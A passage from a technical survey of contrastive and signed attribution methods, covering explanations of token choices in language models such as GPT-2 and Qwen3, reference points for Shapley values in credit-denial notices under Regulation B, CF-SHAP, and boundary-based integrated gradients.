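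They also split each concept's contribution to the margin into its effects on the target's logit and the contrast class's logit. For beagles and English foxhounds, which the network often confuses, several concepts strongly raised both logits, so their effects largely cancelled in the margin. Against Rhodesian ridgebacks, a less similar breed, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

Visser and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the two highest-ranked concepts from the network's activations and measuring the change in the margin. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing concepts chosen by the contrastive ranking affected the margin more than removing those chosen by a random ranking. The contrastive ranking also outperformed a default ranking of each concept's importance to the target class, especially for concepts that favoured the contrast class.

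Since the score is again the margin, the test is open to Eriksson and colleagues' objection. The effect of comparing classes is also difficult to isolate, because the two rankings appear to use different methods. The default ranking appears to use Sobol indices, which are unsigned and measure how much of the variation in a score comes from each concept. The contrastive ranking uses signed integrated gradients. Part of its advantage, particularly for concepts that favour the contrast class, could therefore come from keeping the signs. A fairer comparison would also use signed integrated gradients for the default ranking, applied to the target's logit.

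Another experiment tested whether removing the top two concepts affected only the distinction between the chosen pair of classes or also a broader one, such as dogs against everything else. For beagles and foxhounds, the removal also disturbed the evidence that the animal was a dog. Across 12 target classes, the effect tended to be less specific to the pair when the two classes were more similar, which is also when a user is most likely to want a comparison.

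Visser and colleagues caution against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the ten concepts only approximate the network's activations. The concepts in the beagle comparison all come from images of beagles, so they may omit a feature that is common in foxhounds but rare in beagles, even if its absence contributed to the classification.

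## What does comparing tokens show about a language model's choice?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a logit. Next-token prediction is therefore classification with tens of thousands of classes. A user can explain the margin between a target token and a contrast token in the same way as the margin between any two classes.

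A single token has to fit the sentence's grammar, its topic and the meaning of nearby words. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) argues that a default attribution mixes the evidence for all of these. In the paper's example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Default methods usually rank the token just before the prediction highest, which is "from" here. That explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

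The contributions in this table are invented, but they show how a contrast token separates these influences.

| Input word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| "dog" | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| "from" | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

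The default attribution ranks "from" first. The main reason for choosing "barking" over "crying" is "dog", and the main reason for choosing it over "walking" is "stop", because people are more likely to want to stop a dog from barking than from walking. Yin and Neubig's maps for GPT-2 highlight the same two words. To study the grammar instead, a user could choose "bark" as the contrast token, which should bring "from" back to the top. Contrasts work best when the two tokens differ in only one respect. Comparing "barking" with "the" would mix grammar and meaning again.

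### Tests against known grammar

Yin and Neubig adapted three methods. Each works on a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

- Gradient norm adds up the absolute slopes of the target's logit with respect to the embedding.
- Gradient×input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products.
- Input erasure replaces the embedding with zeros and measures how far the logit falls.

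The contrastive version of each method explains the margin between the target's logit and another token's, instead of the target's logit alone. For gradient×input and erasure, this is the same as subtracting the other token's default attribution from the target's. That isn't true for gradient norm, because it discards signs.

To test the explanations, Yin and Neubig needed sentences in which they already knew what should determine the next word. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair differ slightly, and only one is grammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is grammatical, but "Many teenagers were helping herself" isn't. The evidence for "themselves" is "teenagers", so a good explanation should rank that word highly. They chose 12 of BLiMP's 67 sets of pairs, covering five kinds of grammatical rule, and used language-processing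 software to mark the evidence.

The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the evidence always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. GPT-Neo is a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters.

| Method | GPT-2, default | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, default | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient×input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
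| Input erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The contrastive version did better in every case, but by at most 0.07. A random ranking scored 0.58 for GPT-2 and 0.59 for GPT-Neo, because the evidence is easy to hit by chance in such short sentences. Some default explanations were no better than random. An exception appeared on another measure, the total attribution that falls on the evidence, where contrast lowered gradient×input's score for GPT-2 from 0.25 to 0.15.

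Contrast usually helped more when the evidence was further from the predicted word. This fits the "barking" example, where the default method concentrated on the nearest word. Across the 12 sets, the correlations between distance and improvement ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 for GPT-2. For GPT-Neo, two correlations were positive but weaker, and the one for erasure was −0.51.

When GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical word, contrastive explanations no longer had a clear advantage. This isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations. If the model chose "herself" because it ignored "teenagers", an accurate explanation should give "teenagers" little weight. The BLiMP test measures how well an explanation matches the words a model ought to use, so it is most informative when the model gets the answer right.

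Yin and Neubig also looked at how much the choice of contrast token matters. They took common words as targets, compared each with 10,000 contrast tokens in 500 sentences, and grouped the contrast tokens that produced similar explanations. When the target was "he", one group contained "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". When it was "man", one group contained mostly inanimate nouns, such as "fruit" and "ship", but also "mouse". So words that differ from the target in the same way tend to give similar explanations. A user who wants to know why a model chose a male pronoun may therefore not need to worry much about which female pronoun to use as the contrast.

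### Could people predict the model's choice?

Yin and Neubig then tested whether explanations helped people predict GPT-2's output. They showed ten graduate students in machine learning a sentence, two possible next words and, in most cases, an explanation of the model's choice, and asked which word the model had preferred. The test used 20 pairs of easily confused words and collected 4,000 answers, 800 for each condition. GPT-2 was right in exactly half of the examples, so a student couldn't do well just by picking the correct word.

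| Explanation | Accuracy | Called useful | Accuracy when called useful | Accuracy when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | | | |
| Gradient×input, default | 64.0% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 58.8% |
| Gradient×input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% | 69.7% | 58.5% |
| Erasure, default | 63.1% | 46.5% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% | 70.5% | 53.7% |

The evidence that contrast improved the students' predictions is weak. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for gradient×input and 1.5 for erasure, or 13 and 12 more correct answers out of 800. Yin and Neubig report that both gains are statistically significant in a model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs. But in a simple comparison of two groups of 800 answers, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, larger than either gain.

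The students' opinions changed more. They called contrastive erasure useful 64.9% of the time, compared with 46.5% for default erasure. They also judged usefulness better with contrastive erasure. Their accuracy was 17 points higher with the explanations they called useful than with the rest, compared with 5 points higher for default erasure.

When GPT-2 was wrong, the students predicted its choice only 48% of the time without an explanation and 52% with either contrastive method, which is close to guessing. They did worst on pairs such as "son" and "brother" or "black" and "green". Contrast can't help much there, because often nothing in the sentence favours either word.

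In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, a study of text classification, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found little difference between default and contrastive explanations. They asked people to mark the words that identified a person's profession in 100 short biographies, either with or without an alternative profession in mind. People marked much the same words in both settings. The models' default and contrastive explanations were also similar, and matched the human markings about equally well.

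This is consistent with the BLiMP results. A profession classifier chooses among far fewer options than a language model and doesn't have to get the grammar right, so a default attribution combines fewer factors. But the study is evidence against the view that people always have a contrast in mind when they explain a decision.

### Finding a contrast token for a real mistake

Each BLiMP sentence comes with an ungrammatical partner, which supplies the contrast token. When a model makes a mistake in ordinary use, someone has to find the token where it went wrong and choose a better alternative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attempted this for failures on four standard benchmarks, using small models from the open Qwen3 family. It explained the margins with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

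| Benchmark | Task | Model | Average input length (tokens) | Failures | Usable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent with simulated apps | Qwen3-4B | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | Qwen3-0.6B | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

The target is the first token that makes the answer go wrong. Four large language models each selected a token independently, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, two or more models selected exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%. The looser standard could matter because a margin three tokens earlier may concern a different choice.

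Tan and colleagues looked for the contrast token among the failing model's top ten tokens at that position, and took the highest-ranked one that would lead back toward a correct answer. If there was none, they tried the top ten tokens of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. They also required the target's logit to exceed the contrast token's by more than 1, which makes the target at least 2.7 times as likely.

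These tests excluded most failures, usually because no contrast token was found. This happened for 67% of the IFEval failures and 68% of those on GAIA2. On EvalPlus, the first wrong token couldn't be identified in 43% of failures. In the failures that remain, changing one token would have corrected the answer. They are unlikely to include cases where the model made several small errors in a row or didn't know how to solve the problem.

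The exact choice of contrast token may matter less than this filtering. In 12 cases, Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible token pairs, and on average 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most supported the mistake stayed the same.

### What the explanations of failures showed

Two annotators examined a heatmap of the input for each usable case. Positive values favour the wrong token and negative values the contrast token. If the heatmap was uninformative, they looked at an attribution graph, which traces relevance through the model's layers.

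On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heatmap alone revealed a pattern in most of the usable cases. In the first round of labelling, 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 12 of 19 from EvalPlus and 5 of 16 from MATH went on to the stage where annotators named a pattern. If those proportions hold for all the usable cases, the method explained about 18% of all IFEval failures and 12% to 13% of those on the other two benchmarks. Tan and colleagues say on their project page that the method reveals meaningful patterns in "the majority of cases", but this is true only of cases that passed the filter.

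The number of usable cases is uncertain. The percentages in the table imply about 145 for IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, but an appendix gives a total of 57, including 23 in which the heatmap provided no clue.

The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the input. For example, one IFEval prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. Tan and colleagues compared the comma with "and". The word "commas" in the instructions should have counted against the comma, but it had negative relevance only in the larger Qwen3-4B, not in Qwen3-0.6B.

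Less often, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant. In a coding task, Qwen3-0.6B had to list the even digits between two numbers, `a` and `b`, which could come in either order. It began the range with `a` instead of the smaller number, and the heatmap showed strong support from the earlier "(a" in the function's definition, which the model could have copied. In one set of 20 IFEval cases, 70% showed only underweighting, 5% only overweighting and 25% both.

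Hindsight may have biased these labels. The model chose the wrong token in every case, so the evidence for the right one was by definition too weak. An annotator who knows which word should have mattered can often say that it mattered too little. Before they discussed the categories, the two annotators agreed on the pattern in only 39% of IFEval cases, 40% of MATH cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. Agreement later rose to 83%, but Tan and colleagues report that figure only for EvalPlus. A better test would be to have annotators label a mixture of right and wrong answers without knowing which was which.

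In an experiment that depends less on judgement, Tan and colleagues took 60 failures and masked the highest-ranked input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. The highlighted tokens therefore affected the mistake, although the model didn't have to switch to the right answer. The experiment also didn't include a default attribution of the wrong token, so it can't show how much the contrast token helped.

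Larger models corrected most of the IFEval mistakes. As they did, relevance moved from the wrong token towards the contrast token, including within the prompt's instructions. Some of that shift is automatic, since total relevance tends to follow the margin and a corrected mistake has a negative margin. The distribution of relevance over the prompt is more informative. On average, the instructions favoured the contrast token in the larger models but not in the smallest.

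Tan and colleagues found a similar shift during the training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published training checkpoints. They collected its IFEval failures after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and explained the same choices at later checkpoints. The largest change came by step 2,000, mostly in the relevance of the task description and the model's own earlier words. Because they selected cases that the first checkpoint got wrong, later checkpoints would be likely to do better on them even if the model had not improved overall.

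### Failures that remained unexplained

The attribution graph helped in some cases where the heatmap didn't. One prompt told Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request and then answer it, starting the answer with a double angle bracket. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word in the prompt, instead of the bracket. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both tokens. The graph showed that evidence for the bracket grew sharply at layer 16 and briefly exceeded the evidence for "First". Large contributions at layers 18, 20 and 23 then put "First" ahead again.

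Many of the MATH failures stayed unexplained even with the graph. In one, the model had computed $1.0175^{20}$ as far as 1.4, then chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit (the value is 1.415). A heatmap can show whether the model used the numbers 1.0175 and 20, but the mistake probably arose in the arithmetic that combined them. Tan and colleagues suggest tracing individual neurons, because their graphs add up all the relevance at each token and layer.

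In another MATH case, most of the relevance went to the start-of-text marker and very little to the reasoning in the prompt. Language models often attend heavily to this marker, whatever the text says. Tan and colleagues leave it and other special tokens out when they scale their heatmaps, so a heatmap that looks clear may show only part of what produced the margin.

### Why GPT-2's raw logits distort relevance

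Using a contrast token can also prevent heatmaps with reversed signs. Methods that conserve relevance divide up the number the user starts with, and GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100. The relevance values then have to add up to about −100, so words that made the predicted token more likely can end up with negative relevance. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) reports this reversal in GPT-2.

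Suppose the target token's logit is −100, the average over the vocabulary is −107 and the closest rival's logit is −102. An attribution of the raw logit has to distribute −100, even though the target leads the average by 7 and its rival by 2. Nearly all of the −100 is an offset that the tokens share, which has no effect on the probabilities because softmax depends only on differences between logits.

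Chen and colleagues tested explanations on 300 sentences. They erased each sentence's words in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and recorded the target's probability after each erasure. An explanation passed if the average probability was lower when the most relevant words were erased first. With raw logits, AttnLRP passed on 6% of sentences, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they subtracted the vocabulary's average logit from the target's, it passed on 99%.

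Subtracting the average, or centring, is nearly the same as the mean contrast used for image classifiers. For a vocabulary of $n$ tokens,

$$z_t - \bar{z} = \frac{n-1}{n}\left(z_t - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s \neq t} z_s\right).$$

The fraction in front is almost 1. Centring removes the offset, but it gives every token equal weight when comparing it with the target, and most of those tokens would be ungrammatical or absurd. The explanation of "barking" would therefore still emphasise "from". The margin between two tokens also removes the offset, without centring.

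If Yin and Neubig used GPT-2's raw logits for their default explanations, some of the advantage they found for contrastive explanations could have come from removing the offset rather than from isolating one aspect of the choice. On their measure of how much attribution falls on the evidence, default erasure scored −0.21 for GPT-2 but +0.30 for GPT-Neo. Repeating the test with centred logits would separate the two effects.

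Chen and colleagues also used token margins to study how GPT-2 handles repeated names. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the next word should be "Alice". They explained the margin of the repeated name over the other name in 100 such prompts. With AttnLRP, the first "Bob" received 43.7% of the positive relevance and the second only 2.1%. In control prompts where no name was repeated, a name in the second "Bob" position received 54.5% of it for predicting itself. The difference fits earlier research, which found parts of GPT-2 that detect a repeated name and suppress it.

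### Signed contributions without a contrast token

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, avoid the search for a contrast token by explaining a complete response. Their method, DeltaTrace, starts with the log-probability of the response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It then replaces the prompt tokens under study with the end-of-sequence token, keeps the response fixed and calculates the log-probability again. If $F$ is the log-probability, the contributions $A_i$ add up to the change:

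$$\sum_i A_i = F(\text{original prompt}) - F(\text{masked prompt}).$$

Relative to the masked prompt, token $i$ supported the response if $A_i$ is positive and opposed it if $A_i$ is negative.

DeltaTrace divides the change by working backwards through the model, as gradient methods do, but it replaces the slope at one point with the slope of a straight line between the two runs. For a score of $x^2$, an input of 3 and a reference point of 0, this gives an attribution of 9, the same as integrated gradients. When an operation multiplies two changing numbers, the method splits their joint effect equally. If an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3, the product grows by 1.6, and the method assigns 0.8 to each.

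GPT-2's offset isn't a problem for DeltaTrace, because a log-probability already compares the chosen token with the whole vocabulary. This comparison gives likely tokens more weight, much as the weighted contrast does for image classifiers. If "crying" and "walking" were the only rivals to "barking", the weighted contrast would be 0.80 for "dog", 0.78 for "stop" and 0.10 for "from". The weighted contrast mostly removes the effect of the grammar that the three words share, but it doesn't show that "dog" matters for choosing "barking" over "crying", and "stop" for choosing it over "walking".

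A user with an alternative in mind could run DeltaTrace on both options and subtract one attribution from the other. For two possible next tokens, this gives an exact attribution of the change in the margin between them, because the model's internal calculations are the same for both and the backward pass is linear once those calculations are fixed.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples of retrieval, multi-step questions and mathematics, using Qwen3-8B. In one test, they masked the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the response's log-probability fell. DeltaTrace did best of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On MATH it scored 0.232, compared with 0.368 for AttnLRP (lower is better). This test suits DeltaTrace because both use the same masking token and log-probability.

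Another test, which doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, measured how much of the known evidence each method recovered within a limited number of tokens. When the model had to retrieve two numbers hidden in a long text, DeltaTrace recovered 67% of the evidence and AttnLRP 21%. DeltaTrace also led on the other nine retrieval and variable-tracking tasks, though its lead over the next-best method was less than 8 points on six of them. On HotpotQA, where the answer requires combining facts, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 87.5% of examples and DeltaTrace in 85.4%.

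These tests provide little evidence about the negative contributions. The evidence-recovery test uses only positive scores. The masking test ranks tokens by their signed scores, but its scoring procedure prevents the curve from rising, so it can't detect an increase in the response's probability when an opposing word is masked. A direct check would be to mask only the tokens with negative scores and see whether the response's probability goes up.

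## When do positive and negative contributions explain a borderline decision?

A decision can be close because there is little evidence on either side or because there is a lot on both. Signed contributions can show the difference. Let $S$ be the sum of the positive contributions to the margin, or total support. Let $O$ be the size of the sum of the negative ones, or total opposition. If the contributions satisfy completeness and the reference point has a margin of zero, then

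$$m = S - O.$$

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose margin is above zero. Ana and Ben both have a margin of 0.2.

| Feature | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.28 | +6.0 |
| Debt ratio | −0.06 | −5.0 |
| Missed payments | −0.04 | −3.8 |
| Time in job | +0.02 | +3.0 |
| Total support | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Total opposition | 0.1 | 8.8 |
| Margin | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sigmoid gives both applicants a probability of 55%, and a ranking by magnitude lists their features in the same order. But Ana's features hardly move her score from the reference point, while Ben has strong evidence both for and against approval. The lender would decline Ben if the evidence in his favor were 3% weaker, whereas Ana's would have to be more than two-thirds weaker.

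The raw magnitudes add up to 0.4 for Ana and 17.8 for Ben. That difference disappears if the software rescales every explanation to the same total, as DLBacktrace's default mode does. The two relevance streams of its contrastive mode don't show the difference either, because their totals depend on the starting values.

The totals also depend on how the lender defines the features. If it combined income and debt ratio into a single "affordability" feature, that feature would contribute +1.0 for Ben, and his totals would fall to 4.0 and 3.8, though the margin would still be 0.2. Comparing totals between applicants therefore makes sense only if the features, the method and the reference point are the same.

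Some methods use positive and negative contributions to answer different questions. According to the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Rathi splits "Why P, not Q?" into "Why P?" and "Why not Q?", and answers the first with positive Shapley values and the second with negative ones. If the values explain P's score, it is doubtful that the negative ones answer "Why not Q?". Ben's debt ratio counts against approval, so it explains why the lender nearly declined him, but not why it didn't decline him.

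### Which feature would reverse the decision?

In an additive model, each feature adds its own amount to the score, whatever the values of the other features. Replacing feature $i$ with its reference value therefore removes exactly its contribution, $\phi_i$, and leaves a margin of $m - \phi_i$. An approved applicant loses approval if $\phi_i$ is greater than $m$.

Without her income, Ana's margin would be −0.08, so the lender would decline her. Removing any other single feature would leave her approved. The lender would decline Ben without his income (margin −5.8) or his time in the job (margin −2.8). Removing his debt ratio or missed payments would raise his margin.

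When features interact, subtracting a feature's Shapley value from the margin can miss a change in the decision or predict one that wouldn't happen. Suppose a steady income and a long time in the job together add 1.0 to the score, but neither adds anything alone, and debt subtracts 0.4. The margin is 0.6, and the Shapley values are 0.5 for income, 0.5 for time in the job and −0.4 for debt. Subtracting the 0.5 for income suggests a margin of 0.1 and an approval. But removing the steady income loses 1.0, which leaves a margin of −0.4 and a rejection.

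Now suppose that either income or job alone is enough to add the full 1.0, and debt subtracts 0.6. The Shapley values for income and job are again 0.5 each, and the margin is 0.4. Removing either feature leaves the margin at 0.4, because the other still adds the full 1.0, but the shortcut gives a margin of −0.1 and therefore a refusal. For a model with interactions, the lender has to replace the feature and run the model again.

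### How the reference point determines the signs

Support and opposition are not fixed properties of a feature. Suppose a model gives debt ratio a weight of −10, and an applicant named Cara has a debt ratio of 0.45. The average for all applicants is 0.50, so her debt ratio contributes

$$-10 \times (0.45 - 0.50) = +0.5.$$

The average for people the lender has only just approved is 0.35. Compared with them, her debt ratio contributes

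$$-10 \times (0.45 - 0.35) = -1.0.$$

Both numbers are correct. Cara has less debt than most applicants but more than people who barely passed.

Two more features affect the lender's score. Each missed payment subtracts 0.5, and each $1,000 of income adds 0.1. Cara's margin is −0.2, so the lender declines her.

| Feature | Cara | All applicants, average | Just approved, average | Contribution against all applicants | Contribution against just approved |
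|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Income | $60,000 | $49,000 | $50,000 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Total | | | | +1.2 | −0.3 |

The lender declined Cara, even though she has total support of 1.6 and opposition of 0.4 compared with all applicants. These contributions explain why she scored 1.2 higher than the average applicant, whose margin is −1.4, but not why she fell short. Comparing her with the just-approved group, which has an average margin of 0.1, does explain it, because her opposition of 1.3 then outweighs her support of 1.0.

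### Choosing reasons for a credit denial

US lenders have to make this choice of reference. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that denies an application must give the applicant either the specific reasons or notice of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues an official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* does not require any one method for selecting reasons from a credit scoring system, but it describes two acceptable methods. Each compares the applicant's score on every factor with a group's average score on that factor, and selects the factors with the largest shortfalls. The methods use different groups:

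- applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score"
- all applicants

Lenders may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these.

For an additive score, both methods amount to signed attribution. If factor $i$ adds $f_i(x_i)$ points and $R$ is the reference group, the Shapley value of the factor is

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x' \in R} f_i(x'_i).$$

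A factor's contribution is the applicant's score on it minus the group's average, so the most negative contributions are the largest shortfalls. In Cara's case, the two methods give different main reasons. Compared with the just-approved group, her main reason is debt ratio, followed by missed payments. Compared with all applicants, missed payments are the only reason, and her debt ratio counts in her favour. The commentary allows both methods, although they can give the same factor opposite signs.

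This guidance was still current in 2026. The Federal Reserve publishes the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* as amended effective 21 July 2026. Lenders that follow the commentary in good faith are protected from civil liability under the Act. *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists three main changes, which concern disparate-impact liability, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) lists the same three. None of them changes how lenders select reasons for a denial.

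Other parts of the commentary limit what an attribution can contribute to a notice. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't omit a principal reason even if its link to creditworthiness might be unclear to the applicant. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful. But the notice doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the application, so "length of residence" is enough. The sign of a contribution helps the lender select a reason, although the applicant may never see the sign.

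Some borderline applications also need reasons from outside the model. If a score falls into a "gray band" and a person then reviews and denies the application, the CFPB requires the lender to give reasons from both the score and the review, so an attribution of the score can supply only part of the explanation. If one factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic denial, the lender must disclose that factor, whatever the score.

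The commentary's methods assume that every factor has its own score, which many machine-learning models don't provide. Shapley values can supply these scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs a procedure by Nair and colleagues that groups related features into factors a lender could name in a notice. The procedure then uses Shapley values to divide the score difference between the applicant and one approved reference profile among these factors.

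*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses a similar comparison with six blocks of features. An exact calculation needs $2^6 = 64$ runs of the model per reference, because each block can take either the applicant's or the reference's values. The references are real applicants from a band just above the passing score, but the paper acknowledges that this choice doesn't follow from the Shapley rule. The rule only divides the difference between two given scores.

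Even rescaling the scores can change the reasons a lender gives. Suppose the passing band runs from 0 to 0.2 and the lender doubles all its log-odds to make the probabilities more accurate. For a fixed reference applicant, every contribution doubles and the ranking stays the same. But the band now contains only people whose old margins were between 0 and 0.1, so the lender may compare the applicant with different people.

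Blocks also limit how specific a reason can be. If the block for revolving credit has the largest contribution, the cause could be a high balance, a low credit limit or the ratio between them. The Shapley values for individual features don't generally add up to the value for their block, so a lender can't freely switch between feature values and block values.

### Comparing with similar applicants on the other side

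The average just-approved applicant may have little in common with the person the lender declined. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) presents CF-SHAP, a method that uses a separate reference group for each applicant. It finds the 100 most similar people in the training data who received the opposite decision, then calculates Shapley values against that group. It measures similarity in percentiles, so a feature's units don't affect the result.

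In one illustration, a feature of a rejected applicant counts against rejection when the reference is the whole training set, but it becomes the main reason for rejection when the reference is similar accepted cases. The model and the applicant are the same in both comparisons.

CF-SHAP also shows which way to change each feature, by checking whether the reference group's average is higher or lower than the applicant's value. The sign of a contribution doesn't show this, because a loan amount could count against one applicant for being too high and against another for being too low.

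Albini and colleagues used simulated users to test whether the explanations would help people reverse a rejection. Each user took the features that contributed most to the rejection and changed them in the suggested direction until the model's decision changed. They measured the total change in percentiles, so moving from the 40th to the 55th percentile of income would count as 0.15.

The test used XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset. The table compares CF-SHAP with ordinary Shapley values whose reference is all examples with the opposite predicted outcome. Each number is the percentage of cases where CF-SHAP led to an easier change minus the percentage where it led to a harder one.

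| Number of features the user could change | HELOC (home equity credit) | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

According to the paper's main text, CF-SHAP beat the alternatives on all three datasets. But on both credit datasets, it lost to this alternative when the user could change only one feature. Most of the other gains are modest. If there were no ties, a value of 6.4 would mean CF-SHAP won 53.2% of the time.

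The size of the reference group also affected the results. With a single neighbour instead of 100, CF-SHAP's result for five features on HELOC fell to −31.7. With 1,000 neighbours, the result for five features on wine fell to −37.0, probably because many of the neighbours were no longer similar cases.

In the comparison, CF-SHAP's users also received directions for each case, while users of the other methods received one direction per feature for the whole dataset. Some of CF-SHAP's gain may therefore come from better directions rather than from its contributions. Giving every method the same directions would show how much the choice of reference group helped by itself.

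The contributions add up to the margin only if the reference group's average score is exactly at the threshold. Albini and colleagues moved the neighbours back to the decision boundary, which brought the average to within about 0.07 to 0.08 of the threshold. This is close enough for most purposes, but not for an applicant with a margin of 0.05.

Signs can also reverse at the threshold because applicants on each side are compared with neighbours on the other. Suppose debt ratio again has a weight of −10, and the lender declines someone with a ratio of 0.45. If her approved neighbours average 0.40, her ratio contributes −0.5. An almost identical applicant with a ratio of 0.449 just passes. If her declined neighbours average 0.50, her ratio contributes +0.51. Both values are correct, since one explains a refusal and the other an approval, but anyone comparing the two applicants should use the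 same reference for both.

### Starting at the nearest boundary point

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) put the reference on the decision boundary. They propose two methods for neural networks, both of which begin by searching for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class.

1. The boundary-based saliency map takes the slope of the predicted class's logit at that nearest boundary point instead of at the input.
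2. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) applies integrated gradients with the boundary point as the reference.

Finding the exact nearest point is too slow for large networks, so they run several algorithms for fooling classifiers and keep the closest result.

BIG avoids an arbitrary choice of reference image, such as all black or all white. With ordinary integrated gradients, a black dog receives little attribution against a black reference, because its pixels barely differ from the reference, and more against a white one. However, BIG explains the predicted class's logit, not the margin between the classes. If two classes have logits of 8.0 and 7.8 at the input and 7.6 each at the boundary point, BIG's contributions add up to 0.4, although the margin is 0.2. If the method were applied to the difference between the logits, the contributions would add up to 0.2.

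The method has a more serious drawback for anyone who wants to compare support and opposition. For a linear margin with weights $w_i$, the nearest boundary point lies straight down the slope from the input. The contributions from that point are

$$\phi_i = m\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

Each contribution is the margin multiplied by the feature's squared weight and divided by the sum of the squared weights, so every contribution has the same sign as the margin. With weights of 3 and −4 and a margin of 0.2, for example, the contributions are 0.072 and 0.128. Total opposition is always zero when the margin is positive, so we can't use this reference to distinguish Ana's case from Ben's. Using a group of real neighbours as the reference can produce contributions of both signs, because some approved people may have lower incomes or more missed payments than the applicant.

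The same effect may explain part of BIG's success in tests. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with boxes around the objects. These results are for a standard ResNet50 network.

| Measure (higher is better) | BIG | Boundary-based saliency map | Ordinary gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between positive pixels and the box | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
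| Share of attribution inside the box | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Positive share of attribution inside the box | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

BIG's lead was by far the largest on the last measure, which assumes that everything inside the box should support the class, so an explanation that correctly showed opposing evidence on the object would score lower. On the other two measures, BIG beat integrated gradients by about 0.04. SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the image, scored slightly higher than BIG on the second measure, at 0.55. The slope at the nearest boundary point did no better than the ordinary gradient.

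The test also didn't select images with small margins, so it provides no direct evidence about borderline decisions. The search accepts any other class as the alternative, so the reference may lie on the border with a class the user didn't have in mind. The bird images that were close calls between two classes, where weighted contrast did well, provide more direct evidence about borderline decisions.

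### Are explanations less stable near the boundary?

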